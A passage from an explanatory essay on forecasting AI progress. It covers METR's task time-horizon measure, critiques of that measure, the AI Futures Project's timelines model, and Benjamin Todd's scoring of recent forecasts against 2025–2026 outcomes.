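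METR's time horizon uses a more meaningful unit, the time skilled people take to finish a task. METR records these times, fits a curve to each model's success rate on short and long tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports the original result, from 170 tasks and 13 models. The horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019 and stood at 59 minutes for the best model. METR projected that it would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

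Progress since then has been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, which would be complete by about September 2027 at the new rate and mid-2028 at the old one.

These projections need no estimate of the brain's computing power and no theory of what drives progress, but they assume that progress will continue at the same pace and that the test tasks resemble the work one cares about. Witkin disputes the second assumption in *Against the METR graph*, because METR's original tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely include mistakes with lasting consequences. Witkin adds that the human completion times come from a small and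 unrepresentative group. METR itself acknowledged several of these differences between its tasks and real work, and has since added tasks that require judgement. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. This casts serious doubt on using the chart for forecasts about jobs, but less doubt on the finding that models are improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers.

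The measurements are also noisy for the most capable models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the error range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At the current rate, that range covers more than a year of progress.

A model based on inputs is preferable when the inputs are about to change. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extended the trend with a doubling every 170 days and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. It expressed little confidence in the result, partly because growth in computing will probably slow towards the end of that period. A fitted trend line doesn't include computing or spending as inputs, so it can't show how such a slowdown would affect progress.

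The AI Futures Project combines the two approaches. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its method as descended from those of Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra, but it uses METR's time horizons instead of the brain to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. It then projects the inputs, including feedback from AI research. The group used the model to correct a simpler projection in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted in AI 2027, the group's scenario of very fast progress. If that pace continued, explosive progress would start between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moved the start to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

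Forecasters also need hardware trends when they have no record of past ability to extrapolate. Moravec had none for conversation in 1998, and in 2020 Cotra had little more than GPT-2, which failed every METR task that took people over a minute. For conversation, the natural equivalent of a time horizon would be the interview length at which judges identify the machine half of the time, after correcting for chance. The Turing tests since 2025 differ too much in their judges, prompts and rules to provide even three comparable data points. Anyone forecasting the wager between Kurzweil and Kapor therefore still has to reason from inputs such as hardware, or from abilities that may have little to do with passing as human, which can require inventing a childhood.

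### How recent forecasts have scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions about AI, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

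| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

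The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

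Todd traces much of his error to the growth rate. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Cotra had also made her algorithmic estimate more cautious. Todd now puts progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, up from the 65% measured for 2025. Although forecasters underestimated benchmark results, those who expected little effect on employment and economic output by now were right.

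Other forecasters did better on some of the same tests. In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the best model reached 72.6%. They were far off only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They were forecasting about a year ahead, and even a badly chosen growth rate causes little error over one year.
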